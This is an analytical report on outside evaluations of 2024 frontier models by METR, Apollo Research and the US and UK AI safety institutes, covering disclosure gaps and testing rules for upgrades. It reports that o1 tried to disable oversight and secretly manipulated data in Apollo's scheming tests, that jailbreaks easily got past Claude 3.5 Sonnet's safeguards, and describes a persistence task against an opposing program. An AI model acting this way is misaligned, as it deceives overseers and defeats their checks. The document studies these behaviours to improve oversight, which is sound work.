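A developer benefits when its model scores low on dangerous-capability tests, so it has more reason than an outside evaluator to stop testing early. An outside evaluator can also choose tasks the developer would not have picked. In 2024, METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI safety institutes tested several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They usually had little time, and some of them tested an earlier version than the one customers received. Their findings therefore support the developers' verdicts less than a reader might assume from seeing these evaluators named in a model card.

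### METR's tests of autonomy

METR is a research nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long computer tasks without help. For its report on GPT‑4o, METR ran an agent ten times on each of 77 tasks in 30 families. The easiest tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, took people about a minute, and the hardest took about 23 hours. In one family, the agent must get a value written to a file after its own process has stopped, while another program tries to prevent this. METR designed the tasks to be easier than real self-replication or automated AI research, so failing them is evidence against those abilities, but passing them would not show that a model is dangerous.

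METR compared a GPT‑4o agent with people who had different amounts of time for each task. Most of these people had technical degrees. The agent scored about as well as people who had 30 minutes. The margin of error was large, partly because at most two people had attempted each task.

Annotators then picked the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR judged that 68 of these mistakes (45%) reflected a real limit on the model's ability. Another 78 (51%) were "spurious", meaning better scaffolding or further training could fix them fairly easily. The remaining six needed a fix that might make the agent worse at other tasks.

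METR also corrected one kind of spurious mistake by hand. In ten failed runs where the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, staff went back to that point and had the model retry until it took a step without this error. The agent then succeeded in four of the ten runs. GPT‑4 Turbo, an older model, recognised the error in all 20 cases METR showed it, so a scaffold could probably make the same correction automatically. Ten runs are too few to measure the gain precisely (the 95% interval is about 12% to 74%), and METR chose an error it expected to be easy to fix.

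OpenAI's August card reported that METR had found no significant increase in these capabilities from GPT‑4 to GPT‑4o, and referred readers to METR's report. METR ranked GPT‑4o above GPT‑4 Turbo and slightly below the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given the margins of error, both descriptions could be right. But OpenAI's summary omits METR's analysis of failures, which gives reason to doubt that GPT‑4o's score of zero on OpenAI's own replication tasks was the best it could do. The card also describes the test as 86 tasks in 31 families, although another version, quoted on LessWrong, gives METR's figures of 77 and 30.

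OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo only after it released the text version of GPT‑4o in May, so their results could not have influenced the decision to release it.

METR had very little time to test o1-preview before its release. According to the September card, OpenAI gave METR an early version on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. With METR's basic scaffold, the new models struggled to use tools and o1-preview did worse than public models. After METR adapted the scaffold, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. These changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they probably corrected a poor match between o1-preview and the original scaffold.

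METR also gave the o1-preview agent seven difficult AI research tasks, and the agent made meaningful progress on two. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, but the slow connection to OpenAI's models made the comparison imprecise.

In its own summary, METR wrote that the models had not exceeded the best public model but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It had seen strong planning, large gains from a few changes to the scaffold, and many failures that looked fixable. It believed only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limits.

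Showing that a model is below a capability threshold requires an upper bound on what it can do, and METR declined to give one for o1-preview. Its comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports only the weaker claim that o1-preview probably added little to the risk from models already on sale. This is reassuring only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is safe, and METR had not yet published its report on that model.

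Anthropic wrote in its June addendum that METR had done "an initial exploration of the model's autonomy-relevant capabilities", but gave no result. METR's list of evaluations gives 30 October as the date of its report on this model, more than four months after the release and eight days after Anthropic released the upgraded version. Until then, the main public result from METR's work was the comparison with GPT‑4o, published in August in a report on that OpenAI model.

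METR reported on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together on 31 January 2025, at least eight weeks after each went on sale. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), published two weeks later, ranks both models above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in dangerous autonomous capabilities. The capabilities METR measured therefore grew between June and December 2024.

OpenAI's December card summarised METR's tests of an earlier o1 checkpoint, a version saved before development finished. With a basic scaffold, the checkpoint seemed weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an adapted scaffold, which included choosing among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the basic scaffold and about as well as people given two hours per task.

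METR did not consider even the better result a good upper bound. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including many in which the model used its tools incorrectly. METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. An agent that succeeds in 40% of its runs would succeed in 57% if 70% of its failures were spurious and better scaffolding fixed four in ten of those, as it did in METR's small experiment with GPT‑4o.

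Commenting on the December card, thezvi called METR's result "rather scary", presuming that METR had tested the finished o1. But METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, so the released model may have been even more capable.

Anthropic's October 2024 autonomy checkpoint also starts at tasks that take an expert two hours, but it is not equivalent to METR's measure. METR's participants were not necessarily experts, and a model can match the average score of people who stop after two hours even if it finishes few two-hour tasks. Still, OpenAI rated o1 Low for autonomy, and METR's result is a reason to want an explanation of that rating.

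### Apollo Research's tests of scheming

Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. It used 14 tasks to test whether GPT‑4o could reason about itself and about what others believe. GPT‑4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poor at using such reasoning when it had to act. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. However, Apollo used basic agents, and OpenAI noted in the card that Apollo had made only a "modest capability elicitation effort" on the tasks that required action. GPT‑4o's poor performance on those tasks is therefore the result that weak elicitation could most easily explain, and it is also the reassuring one.

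On the same tests, o1-preview did better than GPT‑4o at reasoning about itself and at acting on its understanding of others. OpenAI reported Apollo's conclusion that the model had the basic capabilities for simple scheming that tends to be visible in its output. Apollo's staff did not believe that o1-preview could cause a catastrophe through scheming, but they called this a subjective judgment and said current tests could not definitively rule one out.

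Apollo instructed o1 to pursue a goal strongly, then put it in situations where working secretly against its developers was the best way to achieve that goal. In its December card, OpenAI reported that o1 tried to disable what it took to be an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases and secretly manipulated data in 19%. When Apollo gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue it strongly, these rates fell to less than 1% and to 6%. GPT‑4o did neither. The scenarios were artificial by design, so the results show that o1 could behave this way but do not predict how often it would in ordinary use.

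Apollo could not read o1's hidden reasoning, so it prompted the model for short summaries, which may have left out or misrepresented the model's motives. The full text would have helped Apollo tell deliberate deception from mistakes.

Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause catastrophic outcomes because it did not seem capable enough of acting independently, but Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that ability directly. METR had designed its tests to measure it but could not set an upper bound, so neither assessment settles whether o1 could act independently enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo's findings had no direct effect on OpenAI's ratings because OpenAI's framework had no separate threshold for scheming.

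### Tests by the American and British institutes

The UK AI Safety Institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Anthropic reported that the institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute under an agreement between the two governments. Anthropic included none of the results in its model card addendum.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The institutes had completed the tests during a limited period before the release and given Anthropic the findings in advance. They did the same for o1, and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. Each time, the institutes compared the new model with several others, which they called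 reference models.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American: 40 public hacking tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British: hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| American: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
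| British: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American hacking tasks, one fewer than the best reference model. The clearest advance was by o1, which solved 18 of the same tasks, including every task that any reference model had solved and three cryptography tasks that none of them had.

Some of the reference models' scores changed between November and December, which is a problem for comparing scores over time. December's four reference models were the same four that appear in the November report, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the tests and methods had stayed the same, the best score from November should have reappeared in December. It did on the American hacking tasks, and the software engineering score was almost unchanged. But the best score rose from 36% to 46% on the British hacking tasks and from 47% to 58%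 on general reasoning, and it fell from 57% to 49% on machine learning. Neither summary explains the changes. The institutes may have used different agents or numbers of attempts, or the results may vary a lot from run to run. These shifts of 8 to 11 points are larger than many of the differences between models in the table.

The version of o1 that the institutes received often failed to call tools or format its answers correctly. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. These failures could explain why o1 did worse than the best reference model on the British institute's hacking and software tasks. METR had found similar problems with its checkpoint.

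In biology, the American institute found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions. When testers gave the model specialist software, it scored higher, sometimes above the experts. The first result alone would have supported a claim that the model was below the threshold, but the second weakens that claim because a skilled attacker could supply the same software. The British institute also tested both models in biology but withheld its findings.

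The institutes also tested the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British institute could also routinely get past the safeguards. These results support the 2023 argument that refusals should not count when a developer judges whether a model has reached a threshold. The report on o1 contains no equivalent test.

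Both institutes published measurements, but neither stated whether a model was below its developer's threshold. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their results preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities", and cautioned that judging the risk would require information they had not collected. The institutes had help from experts at American security and health agencies, including the National Security Agency, so they may have been better placed to judge than most outsiders.

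### Outside tests of Google's models

Most of this work does not cover Gemini. METR lists evaluations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen between March 2023 and September 2026, but none of Gemini. The American and British institutes did not use a Gemini model in their two joint reports, even for comparison.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) provides some indirect evidence about what Google disclosed. It rated how thoroughly 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside bodies described their own testing, from 0 (no information) through 1 (minimal) to 2 (comprehensive). The Gemini 1.5 report averaged 1.44 across nine criteria, the highest of the 20. It scored 2 for describing who had done the evaluation, but only 1 for the evaluators' access and resources and 1 for how Google had chosen and paid them. The report on the first Gemini models scored 1 on every criterion.

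Google could score highly on these ratings without naming an outside tester or publishing that tester's findings on dangerous capabilities, because each rating covers all the testing in a document, including Google's own and its work with human raters. Staufer and colleagues measured how much a report disclosed rather than how good the tests were. OpenAI's cards name outside testers and include findings that a reader can follow up. METR also published its own reports on OpenAI's models, but Google had no equivalent from METR or the two institutes.

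### Naming an evaluator and publishing its findings

When a model card names an evaluator without giving its findings, readers learn that testing took place but not whether the results were worrying or reassuring. Anthropic's June 2024 addendum, for example, names both the British institute and METR but gives neither one's findings, so readers could not use either test to check Anthropic's verdict that the model was at ASL-2.

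A developer's summary of the findings is more useful, but the developer chooses what goes into it. OpenAI summarised METR's GPT‑4o results as showing no significant increase over GPT‑4 and left out METR's estimate that half the failures looked fixable. It disclosed more about o1-preview and o1, including METR's refusal to set an upper bound on the models' capabilities and the reasons for it, which made those cards more informative but less reassuring.

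Readers can check the most when an evaluator publishes its own report. METR published four such reports between August 2024 and January 2025, covering five OpenAI and Anthropic releases. The delay after a model's release ranged from none for o1-preview to more than four months for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its o1 card, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes but wrote that their tests were "not included in this report". Readers could not see those findings until the institutes published them.

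An evaluator's agreement with the developer determines whether it can publish its findings. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR asked people not to call its early work on GPT‑4 and Claude an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect release decisions. METR added: "We also didn’t have the access necessary to perform a proper evaluation."

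### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues found that reports usually described what the testers had measured and how, but seldom described the conditions they worked under. Readers can need those details to interpret the results. Failing to elicit a capability in six days of testing is weaker evidence of its absence than failing in six months, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may score lower than one without refusals.

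| Information about the evaluation | Reports that included it, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Evaluators' access to the model, computing resources or time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| How evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| When the results would become out of date | 0 |

Seven reports described access, all of them only minimally. METR's report on o1-preview, OpenAI's o1 card and both joint reports by the institutes are in this group, and they are among the most informative documents on the 2024 models. Three reports gave information about selection or contracts, but they mostly described the people whose performance served as a comparison rather than the main evaluation team.

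The last row matters for below-threshold claims because developers keep improving models after release. An evaluator could state that its result no longer holds once the developer fine-tunes the model further or someone builds a better scaffold. METR came close for o1 by naming improvements that could raise the score, but none of the 20 reports included an expiry condition.

The 0-to-2 scale is coarse, and a report can score well without answering a particular reader's question. For example, the accounts of the METR and institute tests described above make it hard to tell whether the evaluators had a version of the model that did not refuse requests. OpenAI mentioned that Apollo had tested an earlier o1-preview with less safety training, but only as a detail about one example, and readers need that information for every test.

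Developers' own policies did little to encourage better disclosure. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only two required or recommended reporting what access and resources evaluators had. Neither was a policy of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have practical reasons to restrict outside testing. People who work on evaluations told Staufer and colleagues that testing schedules often conflict with commercial pressure to develop and release models quickly. Giving METR another month to test o1-preview would have meant delaying the launch or finishing the tests after it. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements can prevent evaluators from showing their work to independent reviewers. A helpful-only model is a security risk if it leaks, and detailed results on biology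 could help an attacker.

These reasons justify some limits better than others. Telling METR which tool formats OpenAI had trained o1 to use would have revealed far less than sharing the model's weights, and might have prevented many of the failures METR considered spurious. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive passages, as companies already do in other kinds of disclosure, and describing evaluators' backgrounds anonymously. They accept that fuller reporting would take time from evaluators who already have too little.

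Giving evaluators more access than customers can also partly make up for their small numbers and short testing time. A few testers with a week to work cannot try as many prompts and scaffolds as thousands of users will over the following year, so with only a customer's access, their best result will probably fall short of what the public eventually achieves. They can get closer if they have a version without refusals, can fine-tune the model or can read its hidden reasoning.

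The biggest weakness of these arrangements is that developers grant access voluntarily. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. But companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. Such an evaluator needs developers' goodwill to run its next test, even if it never softens a finding. METR did not need DeepSeek's permission to test DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek had published the weights and another company hosted the model.

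### Access by 2026

METR was still testing new models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. It lists reports on OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It had also begun to review developers' own risk assessments, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, and to run wider exercises on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

METR's 2026 recommendations cover incidents inside the company, whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up research. An evaluator can't learn these things by sending a model tasks over the internet. It needs incident records, information about training and monitoring, and staff who will answer questions, whereas in 2024 METR did not even have the tool formats for o1.

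In September 2026, Anthropic made a broader promise to have embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work within an AI company, whether or not other companies did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

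Embedded evaluators could fix several problems with the 2024 evaluations. They could follow a model through training instead of receiving it days before release, check that the tested version matched the released one, and see how the company had chosen its tests. But being inside the company makes them more dependent on it. Whether readers benefit will depend on what these evaluators may publish without the company's approval, and on whether a company that dislikes their findings can end the arrangement.

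### The assessments compared

| Evaluator and model | Timing | Version and access | Main finding | Findings published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT‑4o | After the text release; report 7 August 2024 | Simple agent, limited elicitation | Similar to people with 30 minutes per task; half of failures looked fixable | METR; summary by OpenAI |
| Apollo, GPT‑4o | After the text release | Basic agents, modest elicitation | Catastrophic scheming unlikely | OpenAI |
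| British institute, original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release in June | Near-final version | Not given in the addendum | Only the test itself disclosed, by Anthropic |
| METR, original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First exploration by June; report 30 October | Access not described in the addendum | Slightly ahead of GPT‑4o | METR |
| METR, o1-preview and o1-mini | 26 August to 9 September, before release | Early version first, then six days with o1-preview | Not above the best public model; no confident upper bound | METR; summary by OpenAI |
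| Apollo, o1-preview and o1-mini | Before release | Basic agents; also an earlier o1-preview with less safety training | o1-preview capable of simple scheming | OpenAI |
| American and British institutes, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release; report 19 November | Limited period | Mostly close to or above reference models; safeguards easy to get past | US AISI and UK AISI, without British biology results |
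| METR, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Report 31 January 2025, after release | Access not described in METR's list | More capable than the original version | METR |
| Apollo, o1 | Before release | No access to hidden reasoning | Schemed in some test scenarios | Apollo; summary by OpenAI |
| METR, o1 | Before release; report 31 January 2025 | Earlier checkpoint, no information on tool formats | Similar to people with two hours per task; not a good upper bound | METR; summary by OpenAI |
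| American and British institutes, o1 | Before release; report 18 December | Limited period, version with tool-use faults | Mostly similar to reference models, stronger in cryptography | US AISI and UK AISI, without British biology results |

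## Upgrades and smaller models

A full round of dangerous-capability tests is slow. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish one, including the decision that follows it, within about a month. A company that releases a new version every few months can't easily run a full round on each, so it needs a rule for deciding which models get one.

### When a full round was due

The three companies' rules all start from effective compute, which nobody can measure directly. In 2023 Anthropic proposed estimating it from measures such as cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text in a test set. If a new model predicts text as well as its predecessor would have with four times the training computation, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if most of the improvement came from better algorithms.

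Effective compute can miss improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to use a command line or correct its own mistakes may make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Anthropic therefore added a second rule in 2023, which called for a round of evaluations every three months, regardless of how little effective compute had grown.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the interval to six months. A model now needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. To qualify, it needed either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better metric. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an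 assessment. Anthropic wrote that otherwise "no further testing is necessary".

This rule compares each model with the last fully assessed one, so it can catch gains spread over several releases, which the Claude 3 biology threshold could miss. For example, if four successive updates each multiply effective compute by 1.5, the total increase is about fivefold, and the fourth update triggers a full round.

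In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to evaluate "all our frontier models", including at every doubling of effective compute during training. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* says that each round involves fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities and testing it with and without safeguards. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, but it depends on which models count as "frontier". A cheap model that trails the company's best one might not count, even if it outperforms the previous year's best model.

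Google DeepMind's sixfold rule also called for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The rule may not have applied to any 2024 release, because the framework was still a pilot.

### The two Claude 3.5 addenda

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved considerably on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous best model, without triggering a full round of evaluations, because its effective compute had not risen fourfold. In its June addendum, Anthropic reported that the new model beat Opus on all the standard benchmarks of reasoning, coding and question answering. On an internal coding test, in which a model fixes bugs or adds features in real open-source projects, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Opus.

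Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet anyway, citing its promises to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul AI summit to test before major releases. It said its policy did not formally require the tests, but the addendum mentions only the fourfold rule. The model came out three and a half months after Claude 3, so the three-month rule may still have required some testing.

The tests covered the same three areas as Claude 3's. For weapons, Anthropic ran automated knowledge tests and measured how much the model helped non-experts. It tested hacking with capture-the-flag tasks and autonomy with coding problems similar to those in the internal test. It set a numerical "threshold of concern" in each area. If the model had exceeded a threshold, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the leads of the evaluations and outside experts would have decided whether the model needed more tests or stronger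 protection.

Anthropic concluded that the model had exceeded none of these thresholds and classified it as ASL-2. It outlined its method and gave its decision rule, but published neither the thresholds nor the scores.

The numbers would have been useful because Anthropic's staff had recently given Opus a 30% chance of crossing the autonomy threshold with three more months of elicitation work. Anthropic said the June model was more capable than Opus in risk-relevant areas, but readers couldn't tell how much closer it was to the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless worded its verdict more firmly than in March, when it wrote that its results did not comprehensively rule out risk. In June it explained ASL-2 as meaning that the model "does not pose risk of catastrophic harm".

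In its October addendum, Anthropic reported "stronger capabilities across all domains" for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model did better on tests of weapons-related knowledge and skills, certain types of capture-the-flag task, and software engineering. Anthropic again published no scores, so the addendum does not show how large the improvements were. The company judged that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards, this time without mentioning numerical thresholds. The American and British institutes published some figures for this model four weeks later.

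Anthropic also wrote that neither of its October models had triggered the full evaluation protocol. Under the policy that had taken effect a week earlier, this depends partly on whether six months have passed since the last comprehensive assessment. More than seven months had passed since the Claude 3 card, but only four since the June addendum. The October addendum doesn't give the date of the last assessment, so readers can't check the claim.

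The upgrade also let the model operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic argued that this ability did not call for different dangerous-capability tests. It reasoned that an attacker who needs a model to click through hacking tools probably lacks the knowledge to pose an extreme threat, and that visual computer use did not seem essential to the software engineering it tested as a precursor to autonomy. Anthropic published this reasoning, so readers can dispute it. The reasoning is weakest for replication, since one of OpenAI's replication tasks required a model to buy computing time through a web browser.

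### Clearing a smaller model on a larger one's results

Anthropic classified all three Claude 3 models in March based on the results for Opus, the largest. Applying a larger model's results to a smaller one works only if the smaller model is no better at any skill that matters for the threshold. Being weaker on average isn't enough, because the smaller model could still be better at a skill an attacker needs.

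Even within the Claude 3 family, the larger model did not always score higher. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Opus scored 74.9% with no worked examples, while the middle model, Claude 3 Sonnet, scored 79.7% and the smallest, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 78.5%. PubMedQA doesn't test weapons knowledge and the gaps are small, so this does little to undermine the March verdict. But a developer can't assume that a larger model will do better in biology.

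Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model that Anthropic announced in October, is a clearer exception.

| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus (March) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (October) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 22.2% | 33.4% | 40.6% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 38% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 50.4% | 59.4% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
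| TAU-bench: airline customer service | 34.5% | 36.0% | 22.8% | 46.0% |

Haiku was better at coding than the larger Sonnet from four months earlier, but worse at science and customer service. Anthropic's autonomy tests were coding problems, so it could not have relied on its June assessment of Sonnet to clear Haiku for autonomy. That assessment would have been more relevant to weapons, because Haiku apparently had less scientific knowledge than Sonnet.

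The upgraded Sonnet is a better basis for clearing Haiku because it outscored Haiku on every capability benchmark for which the addendum gives both models' results. If Anthropic was right that the upgraded Sonnet was below the thresholds, Haiku was very probably below them too. The remaining doubt is that ordinary benchmarks may not rank models in the same order as dangerous-capability tests.

Anthropic may not have relied on this argument. According to the October addendum, both models underwent "comprehensive testing" for biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. But the detailed description of the tests begins by mentioning only the upgraded Sonnet, and the results section gives a verdict only for that model. By releasing Haiku, Anthropic implied that the model was below the thresholds, but the addendum doesn't explain whether Anthropic based this conclusion on Haiku's own scores or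 on Sonnet's.

A model that succeeds less often can still be more useful to an attacker if it is cheaper to run. Suppose a large model solves a task in 20% of attempts, while a small one solves it in 5% but costs a fifth as much. For the price of one attempt with the large model, an attacker can make five with the small one, with a 23% chance of at least one success. This makes the small model slightly more useful for any task where the attacker can easily recognise success, such as breaking into a computer. A developer can account for this by comparing models at equal cost as well as per attempt.

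### The other upgrades and small models of 2024

OpenAI tested o1-mini directly and published its scores alongside those of o1-preview. On the hacking tasks, o1-mini scored slightly higher than the near-final version of o1-preview, so relying on that version's scores for both models would have slightly understated o1-mini's capabilities.

GPT‑4o mini had no card of its own. Anthropic's two addenda report scores for both GPT‑4o mini and GPT‑4o on six benchmarks, and the smaller model scored lower on all six, including graduate-level science (40.2% against 53.6%). It was reasonable, then, to treat GPT‑4o's results as an upper limit for GPT‑4o mini. But OpenAI released GPT‑4o mini on 18 July, three weeks before it published the GPT‑4o card, so readers didn't have the larger model's results at launch either.

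The closest earlier evidence for the April 2024 version of GPT‑4 Turbo was OpenAI's biological trial of GPT‑4, a weaker model, published in January. The Claude 3 card lists GPT‑4 at 35.7% on graduate-level science and 67.0% on a Python coding test, whereas the June addendum lists GPT‑4 Turbo at 48.0% and 87.1%. Given this gap, a reassuring result for GPT‑4 was not enough to show that GPT‑4 Turbo was safe. OpenAI's results for GPT‑4o, published four months after the Turbo update, were a more suitable upper limit, because GPT‑4o outscored GPT‑4 Turbo on most benchmarks in the addendum, though not on a reading comprehension test.

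Google's September update to Gemini 1.5 shows how much a model can change while keeping its name. Anthropic's comparison tables put Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.5% on the MATH benchmark in March, 67.7% in June and 86.5% in October, after the update. The October figure used prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't list for the earlier two, so some of the gain may be due to the prompting. Even so, the rise from June to October is larger than the rise from Claude 3 Opus (60.1%) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71.1%).

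Google had extended the Gemini 1.5 technical report in May to cover Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller model. After the September update, Flash scored 77.9% on MATH, well above Pro's May score, though the same caution about prompts applies. Anyone using results for Pro to draw conclusions about Flash, or the still smaller Flash-8B, therefore has to compare versions from the same date.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also improved at hacking after Google published its scores. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports in a footnote that 1.5 Pro's performance had "increased significantly" since the Gemini 1.5 report, probably because of better post-training and a better scaffold. Anyone relying on the original scores would have underestimated the updated model.

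Google published no card or technical report for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2024. Some evidence on the Gemini 2.0 generation appeared in the 2025 card for its successor, Gemini 2.5. In that card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level, and it compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### How much to report about a small change

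Developers have a reasonable case for testing some releases lightly. A trial with human volunteers takes months to organise and is unlikely to reveal much about a model that differs from the last one only in tone or speed. Anthropic also found that frequent rounds of testing left its teams less time to improve the tests. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists more frequent releases among the changes the company had to adapt to, and says they require "scalable evaluations".

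The objection is that small changes add up. Between March and October 2024, the failure rate of Anthropic's best model on the internal coding test fell from 62% to 22%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled. Anthropic made these gains in two releases and reported that neither triggered the full protocol. A reader who relied on the last published autonomy results would have been relying on tests of Claude 3 Opus, which failed almost three times as many of the coding problems as the October model.

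The effort of testing can be a reason to skip a test, but not to withhold the scores of tests already run. Anthropic had run tests in all three areas for both Sonnet releases, and its addenda already contained pages of ordinary benchmark scores, so adding a row for each dangerous-capability test would have taken little work. The risk that some biological results could help an attacker is a poor reason to withhold the pass rate on coding problems.

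A workable compromise is to run the automated tests on every release, publish the scores next to those of the last fully tested model, and keep human trials for larger jumps in capability. Readers could then see gains accumulating and judge when another full round of testing was due.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT‑4.1

By 2025 Google had published a more explicit argument for testing updates lightly. It set an internal alert threshold as a warning for each Critical Capability Level. If a model stayed below the threshold, Google assumed that no model it developed before the next regular round of tests would reach the level. This assumption depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly, so Google also planned to test after any exceptional jump.

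Google applied the rule to an update of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. The March version had crossed only one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks. Google carried over the March results for every other risk, but it could not do so for cyberattacks and repeated some of those tests. The update solved 22 of 48 challenges, up from 21 for the March version, and Google concluded that the update had not reached the level.

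The card shows which results are new, which Google carried over and why, which is much better than giving only a verdict. The two versions also had similar scores on most ordinary benchmarks, which supports treating the update as a small change. However, the card doesn't give the values of the alert thresholds or the length of the testing interval, so readers have to trust Google that the March version was far enough below the level to leave room for updates.

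Google planned to publish one full technical report per model family, with the 2.5 report to follow after the series became generally available. People could therefore use preview versions before Google published its most detailed account of how those versions were tested.

OpenAI's GPT‑4.1, also from 2025, shows why a rule for "frontier models" needs to define the term. Google's card, which took competitors' scores from their own reports, lists GPT‑4.1 at 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's o3 at 69.1%. GPT‑4.1 was not at the frontier compared with o3, but it scored higher than the 41% reported for o1, whose full system card OpenAI had updated in December 2024. The scaffolds may differ, but a model can clearly trail its developer's best and still be ahead of anything the developer had fully documented a few months earlier.

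### Claude Sonnet 5

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June 2026, Anthropic explicitly drew conclusions about a smaller model's risks from a larger model. By then, its policy required a published risk analysis for any model "significantly more capable" than all those it had already analysed. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, which Claude Mythos 5 defined. For biological risks, it therefore ran only automated tests, with no uplift trial or expert red-teaming, and it did not repeat its staff survey on AI research.

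Unlike in 2024, Anthropic published the scores that a reader needs to check the comparison. These are its results on AI research tasks:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best speedup) | 372× | 431× | 285× |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.80 |
| Speeding up language-model training | 51× | 70× | 26× |
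| Training a simulated four-legged robot (highest score) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 19.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 70.4% | 85.3% | 76.1% |

Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 on every task but stronger than Opus 4.7 at writing a compiler, so only the comparison with Mythos 5 fully supports the argument. Anthropic used that comparison, writing that its analysis of Mythos 5 bounded the case for Sonnet 5.

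The biological argument is less straightforward. Anthropic's policy distinguishes between help with known weapons (CB-1) and the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic did not claim that Sonnet 5 was below the CB-1 threshold, and applied the same kind of protections as it had for earlier models that might have crossed it. It did claim that Sonnet 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, arguing that the model was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8.

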